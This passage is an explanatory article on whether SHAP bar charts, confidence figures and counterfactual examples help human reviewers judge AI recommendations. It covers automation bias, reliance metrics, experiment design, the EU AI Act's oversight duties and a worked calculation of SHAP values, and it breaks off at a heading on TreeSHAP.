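# Do SHAP explanations and confidence bands help people review AI recommendations?

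## What the reviewer sees and why it is added

Many organisations use AI systems to score payments, loan applications, benefit claims or medical scans. A person, the reviewer, then sees the system's recommendation and makes the final decision. The screen often also shows a rationale card, a panel that gives reasons for the recommendation. The card's main feature is usually a bar chart made with SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides the credit for a model's score among the inputs. Some cards also show an estimate of how likely the model is to be right, or a similar case that would have received a different recommendation.

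Organisations add the card because they believe people decide better with it than with a score alone. Researchers have tested this belief with fraud analysts, clinicians and lay people. To understand the results, readers need to know what each part of the card is for and to distinguish between some things that people treat as the same in everyday speech, especially trusting a system and doing what it recommends.

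### A flagged payment

Take a bank that screens its customers' payments. In this made-up case, a customer buys a sofa from a phone the bank has not seen before, and the model gives the payment a fraud risk score of 65 out of 100. The average payment scores 20. The bank's system recommends a hold for anything above 50, so the payment lands with a reviewer, together with that recommendation and a card. The card has four things on it:

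- two SHAP bars, "new device +25" and "large amount +20"
- a sentence of reasons: the payment came from a new device and is much larger than this customer's usual purchases
- a confidence figure of 80%
- a counterfactual example: the same payment from a phone the customer had used before, which the model would have let through

An average payment scores 20, and the two bars add 25 and 20 to bring this payment's score to 65. The bars should let the reviewer see which facts moved the score, and by how much. Each bar shows a feature attribution, the amount of the change in the model's output that is credited to one input. A SHAP value is a feature attribution based on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Real fraud models use far more than two inputs, so a card shows only the longest bars.

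The sentence gives the same reasons to a reviewer who has no time for a chart, and it can go straight into the case file. The confidence figure, or confidence score, is a single number for how likely the model's answer is to be right, and it should help the reviewer decide which cases need a longer look. It differs from the 65, which places the payment on a scale of risk. To be useful, the confidence figure has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80 in 100 recommendations marked 80% should turn out correct. Where a model predicts a quantity, such as the number of days a patient will stay in hospital, the card may instead show a confidence band, which is a range, say four to nine days, that should contain the true value at a stated rate.

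The counterfactual example changes one or a few inputs until the model's result changes too. It should show the reviewer what the recommendation depended on, in this case the unfamiliar phone.

None of this shows whether the payment is fraudulent. Suppose the customer broke a phone last week and has just moved into a larger flat. The device is new, the amount is large, and both bars are accurate, but the recommendation is still wrong. A call to the customer or a delivery address that matches the new flat would expose the mistake, but the card includes neither.

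### Explanations that come after the model

Some models can be understood just by reading them, such as a scoring sheet that adds ten points for a new device and five for a foreign merchant. Fraud models are usually too complicated for that, so a second piece of software generates the explanation. It varies the finished model's inputs, records how the output changes, and summarizes the results as a few numbers or an example. This is called a post-hoc explanation because it is computed after the model is built. SHAP and counterfactual examples are both post-hoc explanations.

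A card can therefore be wrong because the model misjudges the payment or because the explanation misdescribes the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model does. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, argue that there is a gap between what explanations appear to convey and what they provide. A reviewer who reads "new device +25" will probably assume that a new phone adds about 25 points for any similar customer. For a complex model this may be wrong, because SHAP values can differ a good deal between similar cases, and the reader cannot check this from the chart. The paper's proposed "explanation card" adds statements about how far an explanation holds, which ordinary rationale cards lack.

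The history of these methods may partly explain the poor fit. Günther and colleagues recount that researchers have discussed them as tools for debugging models and for giving people some insight into automated decisions that affect them. An engineer wants to know what the model does in general, and a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, but a reviewer has to judge whether one particular output is right, usually with more cases waiting.

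### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is a reviewer's attitude to the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the reviewer follows or rejects the recommendation. A reviewer can easily have one without the other. Someone with 200 payments to clear may think poorly of the model and still accept nearly everything it recommends. A colleague may rate it highly in a survey but override it whenever a long-standing customer is involved. So if a bank's staff report that SHAP bars make them trust the system more, the bank has learned very little about whether they catch more fraud.

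Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, as when the reviewer holds the sofa payment and an honest customer can't complete the purchase. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation, as when the reviewer approves a payment that a thief made from a new phone. A change to the screen can reduce one and increase the other, so any single figure for "use of the AI" is hard to interpret.

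Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of it from fields such as aviation. People overlook problems that the automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. In the bank, a reviewer would show the first form by passing a suspicious payment because the model scored it 12, and the second by holding the sofa payment even after the customer has rung to confirm it. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but a reviewer who has no evidence beyond the card can also follow wrong advice without being biased.

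The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The result on attitudes shows that trust does matter to reliance. The result on effort is perhaps more useful to anyone designing a review screen, because effort has nothing to do with what people think of the system. If approving a hold takes one click and overriding it takes a written justification, the bank has given reviewers a reason to agree with the model, whatever the card looks like.

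Data labelling is very different from fraud review, where reviewers are trained and a mistake costs somebody money. Bengio and colleagues note that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. The experiment is good evidence that the bias persists with current AI tools, but it doesn't estimate how large the effect would be at a bank.

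### Two hopes

People who add rationale cards tend to hope that reviewers will accept good advice more readily. An experienced analyst may dismiss a bare score of 65, but would find it harder to dismiss one that comes with two sensible reasons. They also hope that reviewers will catch bad advice by looking at the bars, seeing that the model relied on something irrelevant or already explained, and overruling it.

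A card can increase the number of correct decisions while making the reviewer worse at catching the model's errors. In an invented example, the model's recommendations are right for 80 payments out of 100 and wrong for 20. Without the card, a reviewer follows 60 of the right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones, which makes 70 correct decisions (the 60, plus the 10 errors the reviewer caught). With the card, the reviewer follows 76 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. That makes 80 correct decisions, so the bank might well call the card a success, but the reviewer now catches only 4 of the model's errors instead of 10. The bank would also have got 80 correct decisions by following the model every time, without a reviewer. It presumably wanted complementary performance, in which reviewer and AI together do better than either alone.

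In this example, the card made reviewers more likely to agree with the model, even when it was wrong. With a fairly accurate model, this improves decisions overall, but it also leads reviewers to accept more bad advice. To help reviewers catch errors, the card has to either look different when the model is wrong or prompt them to check information the model did not have. The first is hard because the software draws the bars by the same procedure whether or not the score is right, and a wrong score can come with plausible reasons.

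The second hope also depends on the reviewer's own skill, and some evidence suggests that working with AI can reduce it. In a clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. One study in one speciality is weak support for a general claim, but if the effect is real, review becomes less effective as reviewers get used to the system.

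### The legal motive

Another reason for such displays is European Union law. The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers, the firms that develop AI systems, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. The duties most relevant to what the reviewer sees apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* entry, the instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and, where applicable, include information that helps deployers interpret the output. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the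 European Commission's *Article 14* entry mentions by name. Under Article 86, someone whom a decision significantly affects, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* entry. That explanation goes to the claimant or customer, but a deployer that may have to give one has good reason to record its reasons when the decision is made.

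None of the three articles requires SHAP bars or a rationale card, but the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as a direct source of the information that Article 13 calls for. A compliance team therefore has reason to want a chart on the screen.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas such as employment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by EU product legislation (Annex I), the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were running late. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended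 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, confirms that obligations the amendments do not change keep their original dates. On that reading, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. It is less clear how far people can use this right before December 2027, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk start only then.

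All three articles probably don't apply to the bank in the example. Annex III covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. However, the high-risk cases in the European Commission's *Essential Services* list include a system that flags benefit applications for signs of fraud and passes them to a human case handler. A benefits office could therefore have a legal duty to make oversight work, while a bank shows its reviewers a nearly identical card only because it thinks the card is a good idea.

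It is unclear whether awareness of automation bias does much to reduce it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The labelling experiment also suggests that design matters, because even a reviewer who understands automation bias still has to write a justification for every override. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, unless the system is used for policing, migration, border control or asylum and the law considers the requirement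 disproportionate.

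## How to tell whether a reviewer uses advice well

An organisation that adds a rationale card will want to know whether its reviewers decide better with it. Reviewers can agree with the AI more often while their decisions get worse, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the card helps, even though it is the easiest measure to collect because the software already logs every approval and override.

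### More agreement, worse decisions

Suppose reviewers decide 100 yes/no cases and the AI's recommendation is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, they follow 64 of the right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so they agree with the AI in 72 cases. They get 76 cases right, because they also reject 12 wrong recommendations, and rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question leaves the right one. With explanations, they follow 68 right recommendations and 14 wrong ones. They now agree with the AI in 82 cases but get only 74 right, because they gain 4 correct decisions by following more right recommendations and lose 6 by following more wrong ones.

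In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a reviewer's accuracy can vary at a given rate of agreement with an AI. If the AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a reviewer follows 7 of its recommendations, the reviewer's accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which 7 they follow. In the 100-case example, a reviewer who agreed with the AI 72% of the time could have been anywhere from 52% to 92% accurate.

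Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate the accuracy to expect from a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad and follows both at the same rate. In the example, that baseline would be about 63% at the lower level of agreement and 69% at the higher one. The reviewers beat it by 13 points without explanations and by only 5 points with them. Schoeffer and colleagues also define a quality score, which runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given level of agreement to 1 for the best. The explanations lower this score from 0.60, which is (76 − 52) ÷ (92 − 52), to 0.33, which is (74 − 62) ÷ (98 − 62).

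Accuracy alone can mislead too. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, the AI is right 70% of the time and two different explanations each raise reviewers' accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, agreement falls from 50% to 30%, and reviewers follow only correct recommendations. With the second, agreement rises to 90%, and every remaining override is a mistake. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports something like the second case in an experiment where 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more, whether or not it was correct.

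### The main measures

Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong (Fok and Weld, 2023, *In Search of Verifiability*). Two rates measure how far reviewers fall short of this. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations they follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations they reject. A study has to report both. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), for example, an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

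When a reviewer follows a right recommendation, these rates don't show whether the reviewer learned something from it or would have reached the same answer anyway. To tell the difference, many experimenters ask for an answer before showing the AI's advice and again afterward. Cases where the first answer and the advice differ are the informative ones, and the switch fraction is the share of these in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

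*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates helpful switches to the AI's answer from harmful ones. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the AI is wrong.

To calculate these for the example, suppose the reviewers alone would get 70 cases right, made up of 56 of the 80 where the AI is right and 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. They would then initially disagree with the AI in 38 cases, the 24 they get wrong when it is right and the 14 they get right when it is wrong. Suppose also that reviewers never change an answer that matches the AI's.

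| Measure | Formula | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | recommendations followed ÷ all recommendations | 72/100 = 72% | 82/100 = 82% |
| Accuracy | correct final decisions ÷ all decisions | 76/100 = 76% | 74/100 = 74% |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | 8/20 = 40% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Under-reliance rate | right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations | 16/80 = 20% | 12/80 = 15% |
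| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differ from the AI's | 10/38 = 26% | 20/38 = 53% |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers where the AI is right | 8/24 = 33% | 12/24 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept ÷ right first answers where the AI is wrong | 12/14 = 86% | 6/14 = 43% |

The explanations help people correct their own mistakes but make them much less likely to stick with a right answer. Real studies have found the same trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

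The reviewers don't achieve complementary performance either way. Help raises their score from 70 to 76 or 74, but the AI scores 80 alone. This is a common result. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Where the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, a measure from the psychology of advice-taking:

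weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say a nurse expects a patient to stay 10 days, the model predicts 6, and the nurse settles on 7. The weight is (7 − 10) ÷ (6 − 10) = 0.75, so the nurse moved three quarters of the way to the model's prediction. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the weight can also fall below 0 or above 1 (a nurse who went to 11 days would score −0.25), and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. It is undefined when the two are equal. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, a weight of about one half is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate, but this is a rule of thumb for advisers of unknown quality.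 The weight doesn't show whether the nurse was right to move, because the formula doesn't include the true length of stay.

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, all chosen because they measured appropriate reliance objectively. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and only 8 under-reliance. Measures with the same name can also differ. The review's appendix defines over-reliance as the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. By that formula, the over-reliance rate with explanations in the example is 8 of 38, or 21%, compared with 70% in the table. The appendix also prints the formula for weight of advice with the numerator and denominator swapped. Anyone comparing two studies should check the denominators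 first.

Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used some version of a procedure that asks for one, but a fraud reviewer normally sees the score as soon as the case opens. These experiments could therefore understate how readily reviewers follow advice at work.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

The over-reliance rate judges each decision by how it turned out, which is harsh on a reviewer who follows a recommendation that had a 90% chance of being right but turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares real reviewers with an ideal one who has the same information and judges the odds perfectly. For each case, the ideal reviewer chooses between the human's first answer and the AI's. The score can be accuracy, or money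 if some mistakes cost more than others.

The framework starts with a baseline, the best score a reviewer can get by always following the same source. In the example this is 80, from always following the AI. The benchmark above it is the score an ideal reviewer gets by choosing case by case. That score depends on how much the case files reveal. Suppose that 20 of the 38 disagreements involve new customers, and the AI is right in 18 of those. The other 18 involve long-standing customers, and the human is right in 12 of those. The ideal reviewer follows the AI on new customers and the human on long-standing ones, which gives 30 correct answers. Adding the 56 cases where both were right from the start makes 86. Both are wrong in the remaining 6 cases, so choosing between them doesn't help.

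Real reviewers can fall short of 86 by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong cases. To separate these, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real reviewers do:

- Without explanations, the reviewers switched to the AI's answer 10 times. An ideal reviewer with only 10 switches would use them all on new customers and score 78. The real reviewers scored 76. They lost 8 points (86 − 78) by relying on the AI too little, which is the reliance loss, and 2 points (78 − 76) by choosing the wrong cases, which is the discrimination loss.
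- With explanations, they switched 20 times, exactly as often as the ideal reviewer. The reliance loss is zero. They still scored only 74, so the discrimination loss is the full 12 points.

Guo and colleagues then divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 6 points here, to put results from different tasks on the same scale.

The split matters because the remedies differ. In this example, staff already follow the AI the right number of times, but they need help seeing which recommendations to doubt, for instance from a well-calibrated confidence score. A manager who saw the over-reliance rate climb to 70% might mistakenly tell them to be more sceptical of the AI instead.

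Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more than the ideal reviewer would have. However, this reduced their performance very little, and most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show people where the AI tends to be right, whereas methods such as SHAP show how the model arrives at its output.

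They also argue that an ideal reviewer would gain nothing from any post-hoc explanation, because it only reworks the case data and the recommendation, which that reviewer has already used fully. On this view, an explanation can help only by making it easier for a real person to use information already on the screen.

The benchmark is an estimate, and it can be too high when every case is different. The simplest calculation then treats each case as its own category, which in effect lets the ideal reviewer know the outcome in advance. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases and reached the same conclusions. The framework also covers only a choice between two given answers, so it would not apply to the nurse who settled on 7 days. The two losses are hard to treat separately in practice, since a change to the screen that reduces one will probably affect the other.

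### Who should see what

If half the participants get the full card and half get the bare case file, nobody can tell whether the score or the reasons made the difference. A good study therefore assigns people at random to four groups, a design that the research on fraud analysts partly follows:

- case data only
- case data and the AI's score
- case data, score and explanation
- case data, score and a meaningless explanation, the placebo

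The data-only group shows how well people do alone, which any claim of complementary performance requires. Comparing it with the score group isolates the effect of the advice. Comparing the score group with the explanation group isolates what the explanation adds, which is the comparison that matters to a bank that already shows its reviewers a score. Many apparent benefits of explanations may disappear in this second comparison. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many experiments) in which AI help improved people's performance, but explanations added nothing beyond the prediction.

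A placebo looks like an explanation but has no useful content, such as a SHAP chart with randomly assigned bars. Researchers use one because people may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. If the real chart and the random one raise agreement by the same amount, the information in the real chart can't be the cause. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that very few studies include a placebo, and describes one in which meaningless explanations strongly increased agreement with the AI compared with no explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo to test written explanations of SHAP values. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they raised stated confidence because text was present, regardless of its content. The study used language models in place of human readers, so it is more useful as an example of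 the method than as evidence of what people would do.

A placebo group can't replace the score-only group, because a random explanation can lower trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), Papenmeier and colleagues gave people no explanation, a faithful one or a random one. With a moderately accurate classifier, the random explanations lowered trust but the faithful ones did not. If the study had compared only those two groups, the faithful explanations would have wrongly seemed to raise trust.

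All groups should also work on the same cases. Otherwise one group may do better because it had easier ones.

### Why the AI must sometimes be wrong

A study can't measure whether people catch errors if the AI makes none. Even if the AI is right in only 98 cases out of 100, a reviewer who approves everything without reading scores 98. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that when the AI is nearly perfect, every type of explanation appears to work well, whether or not people evaluate the answers. The paper adds that the task must be hard enough for the explanation to matter. People who can easily solve the problem themselves don't need an explanation.

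An experiment needs enough AI errors to measure over-reliance reliably. In a session of 30 cases with an AI that is 90% accurate, each person sees only about three wrong recommendations. But adding many more errors may make participants warier than they would be at work. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to over-rely on highly capable AI and under-rely on weaker AI. It is safer to test more people or more cases at a realistic error rate. Ideally, the errors should also come from the real model, since invented ones may be easier to spot. The AI was simulated in 7 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

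The AI's accuracy relative to the participants' also matters. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reviewer could hardly improve on it. No explanation could have produced much complementary performance, so a null result would have been weak evidence that the explanations were unhelpful.

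### Why questionnaires are not enough

Questionnaires are easy to run, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the 2026 review used some subjective measure alongside behaviour. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) includes a typical trust survey, which asks people to rate statements such as "I can depend on the AI" on a seven-point scale. These ratings don't measure whether a reviewer will notice when the AI is wrong about a particular payment.

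Ratings of clarity and satisfaction have a similar problem. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that explanations make people feel they understand a model better, but only about half of the relevant studies found that they increase trust. Lukassen and colleagues cite research in which users found placebo explanations just as satisfying as ones they could act on, so a bank that chose its card by satisfaction score could easily end up with the placebo. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general warning. Surveys are still useful for finding out that reviewers can't read the chart or dislike the layout.

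Attitudes are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, people who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often, but differences in trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation. By contrast, students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI despite expressing low trust in it, partly because it was available at two in the morning, when human experts were not.

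A high trust score may be a bad sign. In the fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more made less use of the underlying evidence, where they could have found the AI's mistakes. One participant with little trust explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

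## How SHAP values are calculated

The sofa payment scores 65 and the average payment scores 20, so a SHAP chart divides the 45-point difference among the inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule for dividing it in 1953, as a way to share out what a group of players earns together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based SHAP on this rule.

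In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. How much an employee adds depends on who else is there, since a salesperson adds little when nobody is making the product. Shapley's solution averages what the employee adds over all the groups they could join.

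### The formula

In SHAP, the inputs take the place of the employees and the model's score takes the place of the profit. The SHAP value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ (the Greek letter phi) is the length of the input's bar, and d is the number of inputs.
- S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is how many inputs it contains. The Σ adds up the results for every such set, including the empty one.
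- v(S) is the score the model gives, on average, when only the inputs in S are known.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in that score when i becomes known as well.
- The part with exclamation marks is a weight. (3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! equals 1.) If someone revealed the inputs one at a time in random order, the weight is the chance that exactly the inputs in S would come before i.

A SHAP value is therefore the average change in the score when an input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing them.

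### The sofa payment by hand

To keep the sum short, let the model have only two inputs.

| What is known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 20 |
| New device only | 30 |
| Large amount only | 25 |
| Both | 65 |

The device and the amount can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. If the device comes first, it raises the score from 20 to 30, and the amount then raises it to 65. If the amount comes first, it raises the score from 20 to 25, and the device then raises it to 65.

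- New device: (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25
- Large amount: (5 + 35) ÷ 2 = 20

The bars add up to the 45 points above the average. Three inputs could be added in six orders, and each input would have four sets of other inputs to check, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

### Why removing the device costs 40 points

Treating the device as unknown lowers the score in the table from 65 to 25, a drop of 40 points. Subtracting the device's bar from 65 would suggest a score of 40 instead. Treating the amount as unknown lowers the score by 35 points. The two drops add up to 75 points, although there are only 45 to explain.

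The device and the amount interact. The device adds 10 points by itself and the amount adds 5, but together they add 45, so 30 of the points appear only when both are present. Removing either input loses all 30. SHAP splits these 30 points equally, so the device gets 10 + 15 = 25 and the amount gets 5 + 15 = 20.

The chart doesn't show any of this. A different model, in which a new device always adds 25 points and a large amount always adds 20, would produce the same two bars. That model would score a small payment from a new phone at 45 points, whereas the bank's model scores a payment from a new phone at 30 when the amount is unknown.

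*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) proposes SHAP interaction values, which would list the shared 30 points separately from the 10 and the 5. The researchers also tested whether people find an equal split natural. They showed 34 online participants a model in which a fever and a cough together raised a disease risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points. An equal split was the most common answer. The two symptoms played identical roles in that model, so the result is weaker evidence about unequal cases like the sofa payment.

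### What it means for an input to be absent

Most models need a value in every field, so the software can't leave one blank. It fills the gap with stand-in values and averages the resulting scores. To get the 30 in the table, for example, it might keep the new device and use the amounts from eight other payments. If one amount is large and gives a score of 65, and the other seven are ordinary and give 25 each, the average is 30. The source of the stand-in values is called the background.

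Treating a feature as unknown is different from assuming it has a normal value. A large payment scores 25 points when the device is unknown, but that is an average that includes some new phones, so the same payment from a familiar phone would score a little less.

The simplest background is a fixed baseline, a single reference case that supplies all the missing values, but choosing one is difficult. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for all three. A man's gender gets a bar of zero if the data codes men as 0, but an equivalent model gives the same man a bar of −10 if the data codes men as 1.

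A marginal background instead draws the missing values from many real cases, ignoring the known values. This can create combinations that never occur, such as a customer who opened an account yesterday and has ten years of payment history. A conditional background avoids this by drawing only from cases that fit the known values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent.

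The difference is easy to see with two correlated inputs, an example adapted from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). Say a model looks only at the device, and gives 60 points to a new phone and 10 to a familiar one. The data also records whether the banking app was recently installed, which the model ignores. One payment in five comes from a new phone, and a new phone always has a newly installed app. The average score is 20. For a payment from a new phone, the bars are:

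| Background | Starting score | New device | New app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (familiar phone, old app) | 10 | +50 | 0 |
| Marginal | 20 | +40 | 0 |
| Conditional | 20 | +20 | +20 |

The conditional method gives the app half the credit because a new app implies a new phone. Learning either fact first raises the expected score from 20 to 60, so whichever comes first gets all 40 points.

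This also happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict deaths within five years using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional method gave credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use, because it is correlated with inputs the model did use.

They argue that the right background depends on the purpose. In one test, they ranked the inputs behind loan applicants' default risk and set the top ones to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. The loan test was almost bound to favour the marginal method, since changing an input that the model ignores can't change its output. But a rationale card is supposed to show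 what the model did, so the marginal method seems the better choice for it. The conditional method is useful in audits, where it can expose a model that uses a stand-in, such as a postcode, for a protected characteristic.

### Eight versions of the same chart

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional background but suggested the marginal one as a practical approximation, and most software now uses the marginal version. Others have proposed further backgrounds. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, compared eight versions that a live payment system could run:

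| Version | What replaces an absent input |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero |
| Mean baseline | The input's average value |
| Uniform | A random value from a set range, with every value equally likely |
| Marginal | Values taken together from a random case |
| Joint-marginal | A value drawn separately for each absent input, which also breaks the links among them |
| Conditional | Values from cases similar to this one on the known inputs |
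| Search counterfactual | Values from an altered version of the case that gets a different result |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases whose scores fall in a chosen range |

The last two change what the chart explains. With a background filtered to payments that the model let through, the bars would explain why this payment scored higher than an approved one rather than the average one. The study left out causal versions. These need a diagram of which inputs cause which, and Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that most applications lack one.

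### KernelSHAP and sampling error

The hand calculation needed four scores. Each extra input doubles that number, so ten inputs need 1,024. The fraud data in the Feedzai study has 54 inputs, which would require about 18 quadrillion scores, each an average over many background cases.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper as SHAP, works with any model and scores only a sample of the sets. It fits the bars by weighted regression, so that for each sampled set S of known inputs, the starting score plus the bars of those inputs comes as close as possible to v(S). All the bars must add up to the full difference from the average. With d inputs, the weight of a set is (d − 1) ÷ [number of sets of that size × |S| × (d − |S|)], so very small and very large sets count most.

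For the sofa payment, the device's bar should be close to 10 and the amount's bar close to 5, but the two must add up to 45. The split with the smallest total squared error is 25 and 20, which puts each bar 15 points above its target. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression gives the Shapley values when it includes every set.

When KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the possible sets of inputs, two runs on the same payment can produce different bars. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran the method 250 times on one prediction of a person's income and found that nearly all the error was random, with no noticeable bias in one direction. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many sets. The original KernelSHAP doesn't estimate this error, but Covert and Lee show how to do so and how to tell when the sample is large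 enough. In an example in *Shapley Values* (2025), a formula for the error was already accurate with a sample of 256.

A reviewer can't detect sampling error by adding up the bars, because KernelSHAP forces them to total 45 on every run, even if one run gives the device 27 points and another gives it 23. A second run could also reverse the order of two inputs with bars of similar length. If the card has room for only four bars, an input shown after one run could be missing after the next.

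Better sampling improves SHAP estimates. Covert and Lee pair each sampled set of inputs with the set of all the inputs it leaves out, which makes the results more stable. In *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, Olsen and Jullum (2024) replaced weights that depended on chance with fixed ones and needed 5% to 50% fewer sets for the same accuracy.

The background adds error too. A marginal average over 100 payments will differ somewhat from an average over another 100. Conditional backgrounds are harder still, because few past cases match a payment on many inputs at once. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which every value in a record is unique. Knowing any one input then leaves only the record itself to average over, so all the inputs get equal bars whatever the model does. Software therefore has to estimate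 which values go together. The package *shapr* (2025) does this, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does it with large models built for data in tables.

### TreeSHAP

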